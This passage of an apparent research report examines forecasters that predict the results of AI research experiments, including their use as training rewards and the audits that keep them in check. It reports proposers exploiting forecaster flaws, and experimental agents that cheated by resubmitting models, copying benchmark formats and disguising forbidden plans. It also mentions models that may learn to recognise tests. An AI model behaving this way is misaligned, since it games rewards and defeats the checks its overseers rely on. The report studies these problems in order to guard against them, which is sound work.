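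The judges have only a small effect on the final score, but they let the agent reach the original score in less than two-thirds of the computing time. The agent that picked at random needed all 24 hours to reach 0.684. With the judge that only reads code it needed 14.9 hours, and with pilots 15.5. The pilots count towards the 24 hours, so they slow the agent down at first and help only later. The judge's reading time doesn't count, but it came to only 40 minutes per run for the simpler judge.

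The evidence that either judge helps at all is thin, however. On a randomly chosen task, a random run with a judge beats a random run without one 59% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% interval is just above 50% for both judges. The two judges win at almost the same rate, so the study also doesn't establish that pilots improve the final result, although pilots clearly improved the choices in the earlier test.

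Foster and colleagues also found out afterwards how the rejected candidates would have scored, which a working team normally can't do. Runs tended to end with better final scores when the chosen candidates were further above their group's average (correlation 0.55). This is the most direct evidence that better forecasts lead to better research, at least for an agent that improves programs step by step towards a fixed score.

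### Filters that learn from past runs

Wang and colleagues studied how much records of earlier experiments help a forecaster. In each selection test, a language model acting as the forecaster chose three of 16 candidate changes to run. In tests on one small model, random selection fell short of the best candidate's gain by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte. The shortfall was 0.0028 with a forecaster that had no records and 0.0007 with one that had 320 records from the same project.

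Records mattered more than the choice of model. On the same project, the rank correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Without records, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, it reached 0.89 at the lowest setting. Bansal and colleagues' forecasters may therefore have gained much less from reasoning than they would have from a few hundred past results.

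Records from other projects can mislead a forecaster that doesn't allow for differences between projects. One candidate was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other projects, so a simple statistical method that averages the most similar past results predicted a gain of 0.018. But this project already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. The language model predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035, even without any records.

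A forecaster with better overall scores can still be a worse filter. In a project to make a language model run faster, the language-model forecaster with records had a rank correlation of 0.88, against 0.62 for the simple statistical method, and about a tenth of the average error. But it lost 2.5 tokens per second by missing the best candidate, while the statistical method lost 1.6. Rank correlation and average error cover all the candidates, so they can hide mistakes about the few best ones, which a filter needs to get right.

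Wang and colleagues also used the forecaster to guide a longer search of eight rounds, each with 16 new candidates and three runs. With 244 records from the same project, the best gain was 15.8% higher than without records. With 244 records from other projects, it was 11.6% higher. These figures are averages over only five searches. Collecting the records would also take far more computing than the search saves. At the project's average of about 18 chip-hours per experiment, 244 records take about 4,400 chip-hours, while the 24 runs in the search take about 430. The records are worth having only if a team already has them from earlier work or can use them many times.

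The filter in *MLE-World* depends even more on past runs. The paper trained a small model on 497,056 logged programs for 17 Kaggle tasks, and 59% of those programs had crashed or run out of time. Given a new program, the model predicts the whole printed output, including error messages, so an agent can fix a predicted bug without running the program. On new programs for the same tasks, it predicted the validation score to within 5% in 78% of cases. Copying the score of the most similar logged program was as accurate in 56% of cases, so more than half of these scores could be predicted without understanding the new code.

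In a search, the agent writes four candidates, picks one using the predicted outputs, and runs it if the predictor's confidence is low. It also runs any candidate with a new best predicted score, so that an optimistic forecast can't decide the final answer. Skipping the other runs saved 30% to 40% of the running time across five ways of picking a candidate, with no clear loss of quality. In a separate check, the agent ended with a similar score to one that skipped runs at random but used 19% less running time, so the confidence figures are informative.

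Four of the five ways use the predictions to pick or improve a candidate. The fifth adds a bonus for candidates whose outcome is uncertain, which resembles the "value of information" rule that DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed for choosing treatments. Before any runs were skipped, the fifth way had the best average result, beating 52% of the human competitors on the leaderboard, compared with 45% for the agent without a predictor. In a separate test, the result was 45% with the bonus and 39% without it.

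The time saved looks smaller beside the running time needed to produce the training data. If each logged program ran for only one minute, the logs would represent about 8,300 hours of running time, while the filter saves about four hours in a typical search. It would take about 2,000 searches to save as much time as the logs took to produce, although logs left over from other work would require no extra running time. On three tasks that were not in its training data, the predictor's output matched the real output 53% of the time, down from 78% on familiar tasks, but still above the 42% achieved by the best untrained model.

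## Whether a learned forecaster can supervise the choice of research direction

The filters in these searches select what to run next, and a real score follows within hours. A supervisor would rely on forecasts much more heavily, because the forecast itself would be the reward for choosing an idea, long before any result could correct it.

There is still a good case for trying. Experimental results are more objective than opinions about whether an idea is exciting, so a supervisor can train a forecaster on them and count its mistakes. Forecasting also takes far less compute than running experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* calculates the cost of relying on experiments to teach a language model, by reinforcement learning, to propose improvements to other language models. Testing one proposal means training a 486-million-parameter model, which takes about 45 chip-hours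 on Nvidia's B200. A typical reinforcement learning run needs scores for 25,600 proposals, which would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. Forecasting each score instead takes one query to a language model.

### How much a modest forecaster gains

The forecaster doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a team has n ideas and runs only the one with the highest forecast. Measure forecasts and outcomes in standard deviations from their averages, and assume again that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Each outcome then splits into two parts:

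outcome = r × forecast + remainder

The remainder averages zero and is independent of the forecast, so it still averages zero for the idea with the highest forecast. That idea's expected outcome is therefore r times its forecast, which gives

expected gain over the average idea = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve.

| Number of ideas | m(n), the gain with perfect forecasts | Gain at r = 0.43 | Gain at r = 0.70 |
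|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.39 | 2.27 |

A correlation of 0.43 between forecasts and results corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 64%, about what Wen and colleagues' system achieved on unpublished projects. A correlation of 0.70 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.49, which Claude Opus 5.5 achieved in Bansal and colleagues' test. Suppose ideas raise a benchmark score by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points. A team that picks one of ten ideas at random gains one point on average. If it picks the idea that a forecaster ranks highest, it gains an average of 2.3 points with the weaker forecaster, 3.2 with the stronger one and 4.1 with a perfect one.

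A larger pool of ideas can make up for a weaker forecaster. Picking the idea with the best forecast from a pool of 100 yields the same expected gain when forecasts correlate with results at 0.43 as picking from ten does at 0.70. Forecasters are also improving, and Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that by October 2030 models will have closed 90% of the gap between a naive forecast and the noise floor.

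The formula assumes that the forecaster is as reliable about the top idea in a thousand as about any other. The table's apparent support for very large pools, which language models can fill with thousands of ideas, depends on that assumption.

### Ideas written to please the forecaster

Suppose that one idea in a hundred has a flaw that the forecaster mistakes for brilliance, so it ranks the idea above every sound one. In reality these flawed ideas do no better than average. Only 2% of random pairs contain one, so a test of pairwise accuracy would barely detect the problem. Choosing the top idea from a large pool makes it much worse:

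| Number of ideas | Chance that the chosen idea is flawed | Expected gain at r = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Training a proposer on the forecaster's scores has a similar effect to enlarging the pool, because training makes high-scoring proposals more common. This effect doesn't require the proposer to intend any deception.

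*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the same rise and fall for a system that chooses among five outputs using a score that overrates two rare, poor ones. As the system optimises the score harder, the true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when real language models are trained, the gap between a reward model's scores and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the growth, but helps less each time.

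A forecaster of research results can become unreliable when another model is trained to maximize its predictions. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how other models are built and trained. The reward was the gain predicted by a second language model, which could consult records of 100 real experiments. When those records stayed fixed, the forecaster's rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random.

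The remedy was to pause training from time to time, run the proposals that the forecaster ranked highest, and add the results to its records. Training encourages these proposals most, so overestimating them does the most damage. With these updates, the forecaster's rankings stayed largely accurate. The training also limited the influence of any single extreme forecast.

Real runs on tasks outside the training set confirmed the improvement. On conventional language models, the trained proposer's changes improved text prediction by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.006 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, even with access to 300 experimental records. Before training, Qwen's proposals had made models worse by an average of 0.008. The trained proposer still made the model worse 39% of the time, more often than GPT-6-sol with records (30%), so its advantage came from larger successes. This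 is the most direct evidence so far that forecasts can work as a reward, but it covers only a setting where the trainers could keep checking forecasts against real runs.

Comparisons that use only language models can't provide such evidence. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trained an idea generator on a learned estimate of impact, and three other language models rated its ideas above the untrained version's. The judges may share the errors in that estimate that the generator learned to exploit.

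Some defences need no extra experiments. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a model to propose ideas to a particular researcher's taste, has another model reword each idea neutrally before scoring it, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. Rewording wouldn't remove a flaw in the idea itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recommends pessimism when choosing the top-scoring option, and analyses a case where the learned score goes wrong only on unfamiliar features. In research, however, pessimism about the unfamiliar penalises the most original ideas along with the most misleading ones.

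*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the success of training depends much more on the reward's accuracy among the best outputs than on its average accuracy. A forecaster's score on pairs of the ideas it rates highest is therefore more informative than its score on random pairs, and a supervisor can at least run that test.

### Ideas that nobody ran

A lab that runs only the ideas with the best forecasts never learns how the others would have turned out, so its records won't show the good ideas it rejected. If it runs the top tenth, then under the normal model with a correlation of 0.43, it will reject about 72% of the ideas that really belong in the best tenth. Even with a correlation of 0.70, it will reject about 53%.

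The records also make the forecaster look worse than it is. The ideas that the lab runs all have similarly high forecasts, so luck explains more of the differences in their results. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.70 over all ideas will have a correlation of only about 0.37 among the tenth with the highest forecasts. Retraining the forecaster on these records adds no evidence about the kinds of idea it already rejects, so mistakenly low forecasts for one of those kinds could continue indefinitely.

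AI agents often attempt the same task several times, so one attempt sometimes shows the outcome of a direction that another did not take. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of attempts that began the same way and then took different directions, one of which ended better. They also used single attempts in which an agent took one direction, failed, and succeeded after switching to another. They made 502 questions from 3,809 attempts at software and machine-learning tasks. The model being tested sees everything up to the choice and picks one of the two directions.

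A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Settling its inconsistent answers by coin flip would raise its score to between 60% and 80%.

This method requires little extra work because the attempts already exist, but it provides no outcomes for ideas that every agent dismissed. When an agent abandoned a direction after a failure, it is also unknown whether continuing would have worked. Pan and colleagues kept only questions whose answers several judge models agreed on after reading the full record, which removed choices that remain debatable in hindsight.

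### Research that pays off later

The forecasters in this report mostly predict which method will do better on a fixed benchmark. But the value of a research direction also depends on the later work it makes possible. Suppose one direction will gain two points and lead to no further progress, while another gains nothing now but has a 30% chance of leading to a method worth ten points. The second is worth three points on average, but a forecaster trained on results tables would choose the first and be scored as correct on the next results table.

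In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) makes a related complaint about machine-learning research as a whole, which he thinks should centre on ideas. He argues that judging work by benchmark scores favours large, complicated systems, whereas major advances often come from chains of small, clear steps. A single step may not improve any score.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that delayed payoffs are also much harder to predict. They had a language model sort the questions by how much later work someone would have to see before the better direction became clear. When a decisive fact was already visible, the 14 models averaged 62%. When the answer depended on further work, they averaged 21%, slightly below the score for coin-flipping. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned longest on these questions, and setting it to reason more made no difference. The further work was only the rest of one attempt at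 one task, while a research direction can take years to pay off.

This kind of judgment can improve with training. Pan and colleagues told a teacher model which direction was better, had it explain why, and trained a student model on the explanations. The student then made better choices on new tasks and completed more of them. Foster and colleagues' labels also covered more than the immediate result, since they counted a program's later modifications. But both sets of labels stop at the end of a single task. No study described here has labelled what a research direction made possible for later projects. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* comes closest by using citations, but citations also reflect fashion and fame.

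Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal could partly avoid this problem. He wants researchers to state an idea's "signature", a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and to design an experiment to look for it. For example, mixup trains a model on blends of two examples. If the idea behind it is right, the model's outputs should change roughly linearly as one example blends into the other. A forecaster could predict whether a signature will appear, and a small experiment could soon check the forecast. The supervisor would then reward ideas that are likely to be true, which is closer to long-term value than a benchmark score is, though it would still have to judge which true ideas are valuable.

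### Forecasts without reasons

Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box that does little more than help people prioritise ideas. If it picks one direction over another, a supervisor can't tell whether the choice reflects a real weakness in the other direction or a phrase in the description.

Asking the forecaster for reasons doesn't solve this. When Mule and colleagues trained a model to give reasons, it lost about six points of accuracy, and the reasons may have had little to do with its choices. Reasons can also make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a test called PRM-BiasBench, in which reward models that grade reasoning sometimes gave high scores to corrupted steps that still read fluently.

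People often rely on forecasters whose reasons they can't follow, provided their past forecasts were good. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, accuracy on a single earlier question predicted a forecaster's later accuracy better than rank, citations or knowledge of the subject did. But a track record can be badly misleading if it includes only ideas the forecaster rated highly, or only ideas written before the proposer learned to get high ratings from it.

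### Random audits

A lab can build a fairer record by running some proposals regardless of their forecasts. The forecaster rates every new proposal, and the lab stores the ratings and picks the proposals for this audit by lottery. Si and colleagues assigned ideas to researchers at random within topics, which shows that people will carry out ideas they didn't choose.

Suppose 100 proposals arrive. The lab runs the ten with the best forecasts and also runs nine of the other 90, chosen at random. Each of those nine represents ten rejected proposals, so if one does better than the typical approved idea, the lab can estimate that it rejected about ten such ideas. An estimate from nine draws is very rough, but over many rounds these random audits would reveal a consistent bias in the forecasts. They also slow research a little, because a random idea gives only an average result. A lab that uses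 a tenth of its runs on random ideas gives up a tenth of the gain from selection.

The main cost is in collecting enough results. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of comparisons needed is

number = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

Estimating an accuracy of 64% to within five percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.05², or about 354 comparisons. The people who carried out Si and colleagues' ideas needed 103.4 hours for each, so the audit would take about 36,600 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, it would cost about $940,000. A margin of ten points would still take 89 comparisons and 9,200 hours. These figures assume that the lab compares each idea with an existing baseline, so each comparison requires only one new project.

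AI agents can now carry out many experiments without human labour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents that cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Each of the agents' methods trained a small model for about half an hour. The table shows what 354 runs of several kinds of experiment would take. The first row counts only labour, and the others count only time on the chip or computer.

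| Kind of experiment | Time per run | Time for 354 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A person carries out a prompting idea | 103.4 hours | 36,600 hours |
| Training a model with 486 million parameters | 45 hours | 15,900 hours |
| Retraining a small model to fix a fault | about 0.5 hours | about 180 hours |
| Changing a Kaggle program | at most 0.25 hours | at most 89 hours |

Even the second row is only 1.4% of the computing that reinforcement learning would need if every reward came from a real run. But the audits that take the least computing are of small experiments, which hardly need a forecaster because a lab can run them all. Forecasts would save the most computing on experiments that take weeks, but those also take the most computing to audit. A lab could audit mostly small experiments, but it would still need to audit at least a few large ones to know whether the forecaster is as accurate on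 them.

Random audits also provide little evidence about rare errors. In the earlier example, where the forecaster overrates one idea in a hundred, an audit of 354 random ideas would include only three or four of them. Running the ideas the forecaster ranks highest would expose the flaw almost immediately, but would never reveal a good idea that it had rejected. A lab that trains a proposer on forecasts therefore needs both checks, and has to repeat them as training changes the proposals.

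The agents that run the experiments need checking too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping noise would raise its score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. An agent that knows the forecasts might also put more effort into ideas with good forecasts, so an audit should hide them from the agent.

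As a precaution, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have the agent write a short paper before each run that describes its method without any results, and the system locks the text. This would make forecasts easy to collect, because a forecaster could rate the locked papers before the runs begin. However, each agent first ranks several candidate methods and writes up only the top-ranked one, so a lottery would have to include the ones the agent drops.

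### When running the experiment doesn't settle the question

An audit works only if people can tell how well an experiment went, and in alignment research they often can't. A model that behaves well in every test may have become safer, or it may have learned to recognise tests.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that "we have a real shot", though there are many ways to fail. He proposes starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, automating a great deal of it, and then using it to help automate research that is harder to check. A forecaster could contribute to the first stage, because there are results to train it on.

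A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that AI capabilities research has a permanent advantage over alignment research. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities progress by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment research depends on human judgment, which may be faulty, and a serious failure might not allow a second attempt. If so, automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, however hard people work on alignment. A forecaster trained on measurable results could worsen this imbalance, since capabilities research produces more such results.

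*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute in Britain, develops the pessimistic case in more detail. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. These tasks include steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions, which are the tasks a supervisor would want a forecaster for.

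The central worry is that automated research could produce a convincing but false assurance that a new AI system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers won't think to look for. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but here people might deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

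Bowkis and colleagues also warn about errors that many results share. Suppose ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if a new model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but if all ten rest on the same false assumption, they may provide no evidence of safety. A single forecaster that chose every project could create this problem by favouring studies that share an assumption and rejecting those that would test it.

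Bowkis and colleagues also consider forecasting as a way to train AI researchers. A model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The difficulty is that "the training proxy is no better than your alignment evaluations". If the tests measure honesty badly, a model that predicts their results perfectly will have learned the wrong thing, and audits will keep confirming that its predictions are accurate. The researchers suggest trying out such training on completed research projects that the model hasn't seen, where people already know the answers.

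Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied the opposite situation, in which the target is easy to measure. They chose ten faults with public benchmarks, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and trying to raise the score on three to five benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

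The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people spent at most eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, and because the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

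Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups ended with similar scores. When results arrive within the hour, agents can abandon a poor direction quickly, so the initial choice matters little and a forecaster can add little.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that these successes provide little evidence about research without such benchmarks. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the successes could even be harmful if early progress makes people complacent and leaves little margin for error when the methods stop working.

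Chen, Wen and Kirchner do propose extending Wen and colleagues' method to predict which remedies are worth testing, because some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. They also suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict new faults. It would learn to use what developers knew about one generation to predict the faults they found in the next. This would give alignment research some checkable outcomes of its own, although the training data would omit any fault that nobody had noticed.
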